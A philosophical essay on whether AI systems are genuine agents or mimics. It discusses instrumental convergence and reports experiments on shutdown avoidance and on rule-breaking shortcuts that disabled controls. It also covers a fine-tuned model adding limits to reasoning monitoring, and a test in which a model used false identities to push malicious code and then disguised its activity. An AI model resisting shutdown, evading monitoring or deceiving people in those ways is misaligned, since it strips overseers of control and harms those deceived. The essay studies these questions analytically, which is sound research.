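| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
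| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The last two columns show how often a model was reliably more likely to choose a statement as it became more desirable. Reasoning lowered this figure in all six models. One explanation is that a model can pass the test by always choosing the comparison statement, whichever version from the ladder it sees, because it is then never less likely to choose a more desirable version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and the weakest trend, and Ajayi and colleagues note that its curves were unusually flat. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices rather than more coherent values.

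The test is also strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Curves that never fall fitted the models' choices well on average, with an R² of 0.93. This suggests that the models' preferences have a clear general direction but many local inconsistencies. Consistency also depended on the subject. Models without reasoning passed 68% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing disagreements in the text they learned from.

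The study dates from June 2026, so its results may not apply to models released that autumn. Those models may do better, but performance didn't improve steadily with size, which is a reason not to assume they will. A system also doesn't need perfect scores to be an agent, since even the money-pump argument doesn't require an agent to rank everything on one scale.

Consistent preferences may also have little connection with action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. If a model ranks outcomes consistently but the ranking doesn't affect how hard it works, it has coherence without goal pursuit.

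*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports a related problem in six models asked to judge a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. The models' judgments of single items often conflicted with their judgments of pairs of priced offers. This affects anyone who wants a model to choose for them, but it is only indirect evidence about the model's own goals.

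### Long tasks and memory

An agent also has to stay coherent over time. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that most benchmarks test agents at one fixed task length, so they don't measure how performance changes as tasks get longer. This matters for the cluster view because two agents with the same score on a short task could differ greatly in how long they can keep pursuing a goal.

In *UltraHorizon* (2025), agents that did well on short tasks did worse than human participants on long tasks that required them to discover hidden information. One of the two main causes was that agents settled on an early approach and kept to it. This behavior is persistent but inflexible, and it would score well on a test of persistence alone.

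*YC-Bench* (2026) connects coherence with memory more directly. An agent runs a simulated startup for a year, over hundreds of turns, but can see only the last 20, so it has to keep notes to remember anything older. An agent that fails to write down which clients are hostile will repeat the expensive mistake of accepting their business. Most of the models went bankrupt. The benchmark's design is partly responsible for this link, since it removes other ways of remembering. But the result still shows how losing one ability can damage another, as we would expect from Reynolds's theory.

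These tests sometimes combine properties that a cluster theorist would want to measure separately. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) defines long-term coherence as keeping behaviour purposeful over a long period while adapting decisions to new evidence. Its agents run an online shop for 365 simulated days, with 26 tools and data from 98,843 real products. They learn about supplier problems promptly but see the results of their orders only later, so they must revisit earlier decisions. A good score requires both sustained purpose and flexibility, so researchers would need a separate score for each to find out whether the two occur together.

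*UltraHorizon* tested models available in 2025, and *YC-Bench* tested models available by April 2026. Agents can now carry out much longer tasks, so these failures are not good evidence about the models of late 2026. There is even less evidence about memory between sessions. Reynolds wants to retest systems in new sessions over a week, which none of the studies discussed here does. The notes in *YC-Bench* preserve information only within one long run.

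### Instrumental convergence

Many writers on AI safety expect capable agents to protect themselves whatever their final goals are. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed early versions of this argument, known as instrumental convergence. An agent trying to book a flight, repair a database or prove a theorem will probably fail if someone switches it off first, and extra money or computing power could help with all of these tasks. So almost any goal gives an agent some reason to preserve itself and gain resources.

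The instrumental convergence argument fits the part of Boyd's clause ii in which some properties of a cluster favour others. Flexible goal pursuit and planning would lead a system to protect its own operation, and a system that keeps operating can go on pursuing its goals. Applying Boyd here is an inference, since writers on instrumental convergence don't present it as a theory of natural kinds. The connection between these properties is also contingent, as Boyd requires. A chess program pursues a goal but has no model of being switched off, and an agent whose goal is to obey its operator may have good reason to accept shutdown.

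Instrumental convergence would connect goals and self-preservation in the opposite order from metabolism. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, food is a goal for a bacterium because the bacterium needs to stay alive. An AI agent of the sort Bostrom describes would start with a goal and preserve itself to achieve it. If the goal were to finish one report, the agent would lose its reason to preserve itself once the report was done.

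Some philosophers have tried to make the argument precise. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their off button. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The objection is that a request to shut down also gives the agent information. The request may be a sign that continuing is dangerous, and the agent may also care about respecting it. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone may still drop it when its owner asks.

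Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar study agents in situations unlike those in their training. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. If the agent is patient enough, each goal that favours shutting down then has an equally likely counterpart that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, few of the possible goals favour shutting down.

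*Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who finds a pet albino snake unattended could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these extra options hardly reduce the chance that a decent person will walk away. The theorem assumes that agents can't apply what they have learned to new situations, as people can.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may have limited value for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a laboratory gives more power to someone who wants to develop drugs, and a printing press gives more to someone who wants to win an election. Instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining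 nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the strong version needed to show that AI is likely to disempower humanity.

A cluster theorist can accept most of these criticisms. The cluster view requires only that goal pursuit tends to favour self-preservation, and this tendency may be weak in many agents and absent in some. Whether current AI systems have this tendency is an experimental question.

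### Experiments on self-preserving behaviour

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down if they continued. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

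The models might have been protecting themselves, or trying to finish the problems because nobody had clearly told them to stop. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the second explanation by telling three models exactly how to comply with the shutdown. None of them resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more in that case. The high rates in the original experiment are therefore poor evidence of a drive for survival, although they may show how strongly the models were pursuing the task.

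Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed a study to separate such explanations. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. Some shortcuts took resources, and others interfered with controls that would stop a process. Each task had eight versions, and in most of them the shortcut was against the rules. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

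The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the approved method was available, the models completed their tasks in 98.9% of valid runs. The models were almost equally successful at pursuing the goal but differed widely in how often they took the shortcut, so competent goal pursuit doesn't reliably come with self-preserving or resource-seeking behaviour.

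The models took shortcuts in 37 of 210 runs (about 18%) when the approved method was blocked, compared with 4 of 210 (about 2%) when it wasn't. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was about 8% if it would help and below 1% if it wouldn't. Telling the models that the stakes were critical made no difference. This pattern supports the argument from instrumental convergence, because the models took shortcuts mainly when doing so served the task.

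The study gives little evidence that the models valued their own survival. Most of the shortcuts protected a budget, a deadline or a running process, and few had anything to do with the model's own existence. In most of the 83 cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could confirm as serving the task, the model had tried the approved method first. They found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users' interests. They also allow for other explanations, including role-play and models that realized they were being tested without mentioning it. In the transcripts, models clearly showed that they suspected a test in only 11 runs. The study doesn't cover the models of late 2026, and its rates can't be taken as estimates for real use.

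If pursuing an objective favours self-preservation, then training a model harder towards an objective might make it more self-preserving. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the model OLMo-3-7B-Think through the later stages of its training, including one that rewarded it for answers a computer could check. At 16 points they gave it the same 76 scenarios, on topics such as shutdown and deception, and another model judged whether its responses contained self-preserving or similar reasoning.

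The rate was 25.0% before the last two stages of training. It rose to 38.2% after training on people's preferences and 46.1% early in the reward stage, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger version of the model, it was 35.5% before these stages and 22.4% at the end. The paper reports slightly different significance tests for the smaller model's decline in different places, but the decline is statistically significant in all of them.

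This is evidence against the prediction that more training towards an objective always produces more of this behaviour. It doesn't show that the model became less inclined to protect itself, because the researchers measured what it wrote, not what it did. A second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak, but 88% at the end. The researchers also limited the length of responses, so if the model reasoned at greater length later in training, some responses may have ended before the relevant part.

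### Changing one property and measuring the rest

Comparisons between models can't show why properties go together, since models differ in many ways at once. Changing one thing in a single model and seeing what else changes is more informative. *Consciousness Cluster* applies this method to claims about consciousness. GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, was trained on 600 examples in which it said that it was conscious and had feelings. It was then tested for 20 preferences that did not appear in the examples.

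The model became more likely to object to being shut down, to want autonomy and to dislike people monitoring its reasoning. Its attitudes to having a body and to hostile testing didn't clearly change. Two other models changed in the same directions, but less. The preferences seem to form a group, though it isn't clear what connects them. Human writing often links consciousness with a wish to survive and to have privacy, so the model may have learned to play a familiar character. Or it may already have had views about how people should treat a conscious AI, and training may only have led it to apply them to itself. Neither explanation depends on the preferences being useful for a goal.

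These were also mostly stated preferences. The model remained helpful and acted on its new preferences only when someone asked for its contribution. For example, when a simulated colleague invited it to edit a proposal on monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. A change in what a model says about itself can therefore leave most of its behaviour unchanged.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used a control that would also work for studying agent-like properties. They rewarded copies of five small models for expressing feelings, intentions and a wish to continue existing, and rewarded other copies for the opposite. They repeated both kinds of training five times. Any additional training can damage a model's other abilities, so comparing the two sets of copies helps to isolate the effect of what the models learned. The expressive copies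 were better at resisting pressure from a user's opinion but worse at answering questions truthfully, though neither of these is an agent-like property.

Suppose researchers train some copies of a model to find another route when their usual one is blocked, and train others to give up. A third set gets the same amount of training in translation, as a control for the effect of extra training. The researchers then test whether each copy has coherent goals, acts without a prompt and tries to keep itself running. They score the copies on their behavior in unfamiliar tasks, not on what they say about themselves.

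If coherence rises by 9 points in the first set and by 8 in the translation set, only 1 point is likely to come from flexible goal pursuit. If it rises by 9 points in the first set, stays level in the translation set and falls in the copies that learned to give up, flexible pursuit probably supports coherence. Researchers could then train coherence and see whether flexible pursuit also improves. They would need to repeat the experiment with several families of models, because a connection found in only one might come from the way its developers trained it.

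If none of the other properties changes, a separate mechanism could still be holding them together. Researchers could look for one by weakening a single property and then letting the system continue its ordinary training or use. If the property recovers without anyone aiming to restore it, something is maintaining the cluster. Whether training itself could count as a homeostatic mechanism is a separate question. Researchers could also run the same experiment on an agent's design instead of its training. They could give the agent a permanent notebook in half of its runs and measure whether it also plans further ahead and undoes less of its own work.

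## Are AI systems members of the kind or mimics?

Even if planning, coherence and flexible pursuit of goals turned out to go together in AI systems, these systems might still fall outside the agency cluster, because people designed many of them to behave like agents. A mimic shows properties of a kind without the mechanisms that hold those properties together in its members. A real and close resemblance can still mislead anyone who uses it to predict the mimic's other properties.

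### Stripes without a sting

Many hoverflies have the yellow and black bands of a wasp but no sting. In wasps the bands are a good sign of a sting, so a bird that has been stung once tends to avoid both insects. The bands and the sting occur together in wasps because wasps inherit both, and because a warning works best when the insect can sting. Hoverflies have kept their bands because birds avoid wasps.

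A hoverfly that mimics a wasp is a normal hoverfly rather than a defective wasp, and an entomologist can predict a good deal about it on that basis. Some inferences from wasps also succeed, because both insects inherited features such as six legs and compound eyes from a common ancestor. We therefore say very little by calling something a mimic unless we add which kind it resembles and which inferences fail.

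Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, describe mimicry as a relation between a model, a mimic and a receiver. A rattlesnake (the model) signals to a predator (the receiver) that it is venomous by rattling its tail. A gopher snake (the mimic) has no venom but makes a similar sound by shaking its tail in dry brush. On their account, this is mimicry because gopher snakes make the sound as a result of how predators respond to its resemblance to a rattle. A mimic can still have the feature that the model signals. The viceroy butterfly, a textbook mimic of the toxic monarch, may itself be toxic to some predators.

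Schwitzgebel and Pober define a mimic by why the resemblance exists, while a cluster theorist cares about which mechanisms are missing. The litter-collecting robot lacks a crow's mechanisms, but it would not be a mimic by Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, because nobody made it flexible so that an audience would think of crows.

### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that AI systems are not agents and that "algorithmic mimicry" would be a better name for the whole field. Set out in steps, which are a reconstruction, his argument is roughly this:

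1. An agent sets its own goals.
2. Only a system that makes itself can set its own goals.
3. Existing AI systems don't make themselves, because people supply their instructions, data, objectives and hardware.
4. A program that simulated self-production still wouldn't make itself, because it would be separate from the hardware that ran it.
5. Agents live in a "large" world of mostly ill-defined problems, while algorithms live in a "small" world in which everything is already well defined.
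6. AI systems can therefore imitate agents but can't be agents.

Jaeger supports the link between goals and self-production with the example of a cell, whose parts produce and maintain one another. This process keeps the cell alive, so staying alive is a goal that nobody had to give it. Swimming towards food serves that goal.

Sheepdogs are a problem for the claim that agents set their own goals. Shepherds bred border collies to gather sheep, so that goal came largely from outside, yet a collie that circles round to fetch a straggler is plainly acting. Jaeger could answer that the collie also has goals that nobody gave it, such as eating. But then a system can count as an agent while it pursues a goal that others chose, so having a task chosen by people doesn't disqualify an AI system. The objection has to be that the system has no other goals.

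A cluster theorist has more reason to question the premise that only self-making systems have goals, because it makes self-production a requirement. Boyd's theory allows members in which only some of the mechanisms operate. If Jaeger is right about the biology, AI systems lack the mechanism that best explains why organisms have boundaries and can come to harm. This serious gap makes both properties unlikely in AI systems, but it doesn't by itself exclude these systems from the cluster.

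Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production but thinks the imitation falls short because a cell has no division between software and hardware. The enzymes that read a cell's genes are products of those genes. A program, by contrast, uses no energy to persist, and someone can store it, erase it and load it again. Wilson and Barker excluded simulated creatures for a similar reason. This argument is convincing for a program alone but less so for a robot that has to reach its charger before its battery runs out, although the robot doesn't make the battery.

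The premise about large and small worlds has held up least well. Jaeger, writing about the language models of 2023, concluded that algorithms can't deal with ambiguous or ill-defined problems. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose its moves without being given a list of them. It looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

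Jaeger could reply that everything still reaches a program in coded form, through an interface that people built. But a bacterium's receptors also reduce the world to a limited set of signals. The remaining difference is that the bacterium produces its own receptors. His argument against artificial agents therefore rests on self-production, and the difference between the two worlds adds little to it.

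### Goals of a system's own

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to say more exactly when a goal belongs to a system. They start from the fact that an organism doesn't track every molecule inside it. It compresses all this detail into a few summary variables, V, which then constrain what the molecules do. In slightly simplified notation, the system's own dynamics, F, turn its present summary into an anticipated one:

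V(anticipated, next moment) = F(V now)

A difference between the actual state and the anticipated one prompts a correction. For example, *E. coli* responds to rising temperature by turning down the genes it uses for respiration, because in its normal life a shortage of oxygen usually follows warmth.

For Horibe and Suzuki, an agent must have this loop, in which the summary depends on the details and also constrains them, and its own regulation must generate the constraints. A Watt governor, which steadied early steam engines, lacks the loop. Its spinning arms rise and close the steam valve as the engine speeds up, but nothing in it compresses information. Large language models have the loop, because their layers compress text into internal states that shape what they produce next. But they don't meet the second requirement, because designers choose the objective that shapes the whole arrangement.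 Bacteria meet both requirements, and humans are at the top of the scale.

One of Horibe and Suzuki's examples makes this contrast less clear. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, populations of *E. coli* evolved a weaker response. They take this as a sign that the constraint belongs to the organism. Yet the bacteria changed through selection over generations, and developers could change a model in much the same way by retraining it on reversed data.

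Natural selection preserves whatever helps bacteria survive and reproduce, while training preserves whatever raises a score that someone chose. A cluster theorist should therefore expect goals and self-maintenance to occur together in bacteria, but training gives no general reason to expect the same in AI models.

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, draw a similar distinction between "agential" and "agentic" systems. Agential systems produce and maintain themselves, and at present only organisms arguably do so. Agentic systems, such as those built on language models, give an impression of autonomous behaviour. Gardner and Baulin call much of this a facade because the models only transform large arrays of numbers. The same argument would count against crows, since someone could equally say that a crow's brain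 only moves charged atoms across membranes. Their division also leaves no obvious place for a system that really plans but doesn't produce itself.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to produce whatever tends to earn it reward. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), thinks this seems to show that the system has its own goals in some sense. But Horibe and Suzuki consider the version in which people rate a model's answers, and conclude that the raters' standards shape the model from outside.

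These views are compatible because a goal can come from outside a system and still operate inside it, as the collie's does. We need to know whether the goal operates inside the system to predict what the system will do when its route is blocked. Predicting whether it will look after itself once the task is over requires knowing whether it has any goals that don't depend on the task.

According to Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, whose freedom is mostly limited to forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. Animals form and change their final goals as well as their sub-goals. The false identities in the Mythos 5 test are compatible with this description because they were a means that nobody had specified. Fourie treats the incident as anecdotal evidence of unprogrammed sub-goals.

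### From consciousness to agency

Schwitzgebel and Pober developed their account of mimicry for an argument about consciousness. They think we should assume by default that aliens with complex goals, communication and cooperation are conscious, because we would otherwise be inexplicably lucky to be among the few such species that are conscious. They don't extend this assumption to robots designed to mimic us.

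Schwitzgebel and Pober's simplest example is a toy that says "hello". When a person says it, they normally intend to greet someone. The toy has no such intention, and makes the sound because its designers expected children to recognize it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a language model's output has a similar explanation. In the first stage of training, the model is optimized only to produce text similar to human text. Its answers therefore depend on the texts, and would be the same if the world had been different but the texts had not. So when a model outputs "Sacramento is the capital of California", we can't infer that it knows this, as we could if a person said it.

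Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a mimic's visible features are not normally enough to show that it has the hidden feature they indicate in the model it imitates. They also argue that many AI systems are mimics of conscious beings, so we can't infer consciousness in those systems from behaviour that would indicate it in us. They don't conclude that the systems lack consciousness, only that someone who thinks they have it needs a different argument.

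One could reply that we would have no basis for treating a perfect mimic differently. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if two systems perform identically on every empirical measure, it is inconsistent to attribute consciousness to only one of them on the basis of that performance. This is right about performance, but we often also know how a system came to perform as it does, and Schwitzgebel and Pober regard that history as evidence. If a shop sells both real and rubber rattlesnakes, knowing which shelf a snake came from helps you tell whether it is real, even when the two kinds look the same.

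To apply the argument to agency, we need to separate the properties a system can fake from those it can't. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that if you copy someone who is holding up three fingers, you really are holding up three fingers. You can only fake what the gesture stands for, such as belonging to a club. Finding a way round an obstacle is like holding up the fingers. A program that finds a new route whenever someone blocks the old one has flexible behaviour, even if it learned to do this by imitating people.

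Other agent-like properties are like club membership, in that imitating those who have them isn't enough to acquire them. A model may write that it is tired, or that it wants to finish its work, because people write such things. Neither sentence is good evidence that anything can go well or badly for the model. The mimicry argument therefore rules out inferring a system's needs and goals from what it says about itself. When imitation explains one capacity, that capacity is also weaker evidence that the system has others.

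Imitation becomes harder to sustain as tasks get longer. Schwitzgebel and Pober remark that the obvious way to behave reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A model can copy the tone of a careful planner for a paragraph, but managing a project for a week requires something in the system to keep track of what it has already done.

After the initial stage of training, developers may also reward a model for correct answers or for completing tasks. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that such models are no longer pure mimics, although most of their abilities still come from imitation. The argument would not apply to models that learned mainly by acting in the world. In earlier slides, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) said that mimics which began to evolve independently of what they mimic would be an intermediate case. AI models trained increasingly on the results of their own actions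 seem to be moving in that direction.

### Training as a homeostatic mechanism

A defender of AI membership can point to training as a mechanism that makes agent-like properties occur together. Training changes a model's internal settings in small steps and strengthens whatever raised its score. An agent that forgets its plan halfway through a long task or keeps trying a blocked route will usually fail. Rewarding success on long tasks should therefore strengthen planning, coherence and flexibility together, much as natural selection does in animals that have to find food.

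In Boyd's theory, it also matters what keeps the properties together afterwards. If a model's settings no longer change, nothing inside it will restore an ability it has lost. But developers test each new version and can retrain it if it plans worse than the last. This maintains the cluster across versions of a model, not within any one copy. Interbreeding similarly preserves the properties of a mallard population without repairing individual ducks.

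The weakness of this mechanism is that it depends on what developers want. If they decided that an agent should stop and ask for help whenever it met an obstacle, flexibility would no longer accompany planning. Some combinations are less arbitrary, because an agent needs both planning and flexibility to finish long tasks without help. Training therefore gives some support to predictions about properties that the tasks require, but hardly any to predictions about self-repair, which most software agents can do without.

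Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and exercising the other six independently. They suggest that acting also improves learning, because when an action turns out differently from what an agent expected, the agent can use the difference to revise its picture of the world. This learning then improves later action. They think this helps explain how agency evolved, because even the earliest agents had to solve the problems of survival.

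Chai and Railton call these capacities a connected "functional kind" and suggest that clusters of systems with similar profiles might correspond to different types of agent. This is close to the cluster view, but they don't measure how often the capacities occur together. Part of the connection is also true by definition, since they define expectation as a combination of representation and goals.

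If agency depends on how a system works, an unfamiliar material doesn't rule it out. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* makes a similar argument about consciousness, starting from the estimate that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species with substantially different physical make-ups. If some of these very different species are conscious, consciousness doesn't require one particular material. By analogy, agency probably doesn't require carbon. This would show that artificial agents are possible, but not that any existing program has the right organization.

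### Does human text make models our relatives?

Language models also have a historical connection with human agents, because they learned from plans, arguments and instructions that people wrote. Boyd's clause xi allows historical connections to help determine what belongs to a kind, so one might argue that the models belong to the agency cluster as a sort of offshoot. This is an inference from Boyd, who didn't apply the clause to AI.

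Clause xi is about kinds whose properties change over time. It doesn't imply that anything causally connected to a member is also a member, as the inference requires. A photograph of a mallard is causally connected to the mallard but isn't a duck. Mimicry also requires a causal connection, since hoverflies wouldn't have their bands if there had been no wasps. So we would expect models to have learned from human text whether they were members or mimics.

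Whether an AI system is a member of the kind or a mimic depends on whether its connection to humans passes on a mechanism as well as its effects. A duckling inherits the mechanisms that build ducks, whereas a language model learns from text, which contains only the results of someone's thinking. Still, a model that learns to predict those results may develop some of the processes behind them. For instance, it helps to work out what the earlier steps of a proof or a travel plan were for when predicting the last one. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow that language models might sometimes succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states like ours.

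Researchers could test this by comparing agents that learned from human text with equally capable agents that learned only by trial and error. If planning and coherence were connected in the same way in people and the text-trained agents, but differently in the trial-and-error agents, the connection in people would partly explain the one in the text-trained agents. If all the agents showed the same pattern, the demands of the task would explain it better.

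### Architecture and behaviour together

Wong's essay is mainly about how to settle such questions. He separates the problem of action, which is whether a piece of behaviour is something a system does or something that happens to it, from the problem of agenthood, which is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers can go straight to the problem of action with healthy adults, because nobody doubts that people are agents, but they can't do this with AI systems.

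Wong describes two approaches to agenthood. The architectural approach is to look for the internal organization that makes action possible, as a physiologist would. This risks excluding a system merely because its organization is unfamiliar. The behavioural approach is to check whether the system acts like an agent, as a field biologist would. This risks including too much, since people readily see agency even in simple shapes moving across a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed in 1944. Wong concludes that we need both kinds of evidence.

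In a 2024 experiment that Wong cites, people who talked to GPT-4 judged it to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. Many researchers still doubted that it was an agent, partly because chatbots did badly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Wong argues that general abilities in people and other animals rest on more specific ones, so doing well at conversation but badly at reasoning suggested that something was missing. This is close to arguing that chatbots were not agents because they had only some of the properties that normally cluster together in agents.

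The evidence for that gap is out of date because later models do much better on puzzles of this type. The method is still useful because a high score doesn't show what produced it. Wong doesn't defend the claim that agency is a natural kind, but he notes that psychology and neuroscience already have a strong science of agency.

### Four verdicts and their predictions

A cluster theorist could reach any of four verdicts about an AI system. Each verdict supports different predictions about properties that nobody has checked.

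| Verdict | What holds its agent-like properties together | What to expect of unchecked properties |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Much the same mechanisms as in other agents, at a suitable level of description | Most of the cluster, including properties known only from animals |
| Borderline member | Some of those mechanisms | Only the properties that the working mechanisms support |
| Member of a separate artificial kind | Other mechanisms, such as training and design | Whatever similar AI systems have, even if animals lack it |
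| Mimic | Nothing beyond the process that produced the resemblance | More of the same resemblance, but not the hidden properties |

Suppose a new AI system can find another route to its goal, and we want to know whether it will also protect itself from interruption. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 90% of animals with the first ability have the second, compared with 30% of similar AI systems and 10% of systems of every sort. If the new system is a full member of the kind, we should put the chance at about 90%. If it belongs to a separate artificial kind, 30% is a better estimate, and if it is a mimic, we have no reason to go above 10%. For a borderline member, the estimate depends on whether it has the mechanism behind self-protection. If researchers tested 20 new systems and 7 protected themselves, the result would best fit a separate kind.

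Some of these verdicts are compatible. A hoverfly mimics wasps and is also a full member of its own kind, and an AI system could likewise imitate human agents and belong to a genuine artificial kind. Members of an artificial kind could also belong to a broader kind that includes animals, as the crow and the robot probably do. How finely we should divide the kinds depends on whether we follow Craver's rule about mechanisms or Slater's alternative, which is based on stable clusters.

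### A thermostat and a game-playing program

Thermostats are the easiest case because their feedback maintains the room's temperature, not the thermostat itself. Horibe and Suzuki would presumably exclude an ordinary thermostat for the same reason they exclude the Watt governor. Wong uses Daniel Dennett's point that we can understand a thermostat from what it was designed to do, without attributing beliefs to it. Chai and Railton do grant a motion-sensitive light switch the most basic dimension of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, but they agree that nobody thinks it has much agency.

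A cluster theorist can call the thermostat a mimic in one respect, since it corrects disturbances as agents do but lacks the mechanisms that would make the cluster's other properties likely. It does belong to a useful artificial kind, feedback controllers, which helps engineers predict how it will malfunction but not whether it plans. For example, they know that a slow sensor will tend to make the temperature swing above and below its target, and they can expect similar trouble in a steam governor.

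AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself. Chai and Railton report that it played better as its developers removed human input, and that it found entirely new moves. Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero because it didn't learn from human games, but Jaeger's description of a small world still applies, since the rules define every possible position and what counts as winning.

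AlphaZero is best regarded as a member of a separate artificial kind. Reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves connect its planning with its flexible pursuit of a win, so we can expect the same connection in other programs built this way, even for games that nobody has tried yet. We have no reason to expect such a program to resist if someone ends the game early, because neither its training nor its search gives it anything to gain from playing on.

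### A chatbot and an agent with tools

A chatbot that answers one question about California's capital and then stops is a mimic with respect to agency. Chai and Railton point out that early chatbots only reacted to prompts, which determined what they did. If the chatbot adds that it loves geography, imitation is enough to explain the remark. Its correct answer still supports a prediction, because a model that knows one state capital probably knows the other forty-nine, but that prediction is about its accuracy, not its goals.

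This verdict applies to the chatbot as people use it. Developers can put the same model into a program that gives it tools, notes and a task lasting several days, and the resulting system may have many more agent-like properties. Similarly, what a stem cell can become depends partly on its surroundings.

Chai and Railton describe an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it checks the schedules, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before and pays. If the first cinema is full, a good agent will try another. This is real flexibility, and it requires some planning. The agent's notes can help keep its behaviour consistent, and its training on completed tasks gives these properties a common cause.

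Several properties are still missing or doubtful. It isn't clear whether the agent's boundary includes its notes or the computers it runs on, and the agent isn't obviously worse off if the film is sold out. Fourie reports that Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros tested large language models against the three conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and concluded that current models are not agents. Tools and memory might help such a system actively regulate its surroundings, but they don't give it standards that come from its own survival.

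An AI agent that can recover from obstacles is best classed as a borderline member of the broad cluster. It may also be a typical member of an artificial kind, if researchers find that the same properties go together in agents from different developers. If we called it only a mimic, we would have no reason to expect an agent that recovers from one obstacle to recover from the next, so we would underestimate it. Full membership would imply needs and self-maintenance, for which there is little evidence.

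An AI agent's descriptions of itself deserve less weight than its actions. If the agent writes that it is afraid of deletion, that is roughly what a mimic of human writers would write. If it secretly copies its notes to a second computer, that is better evidence of self-maintenance, though it might have done so only to finish a task.
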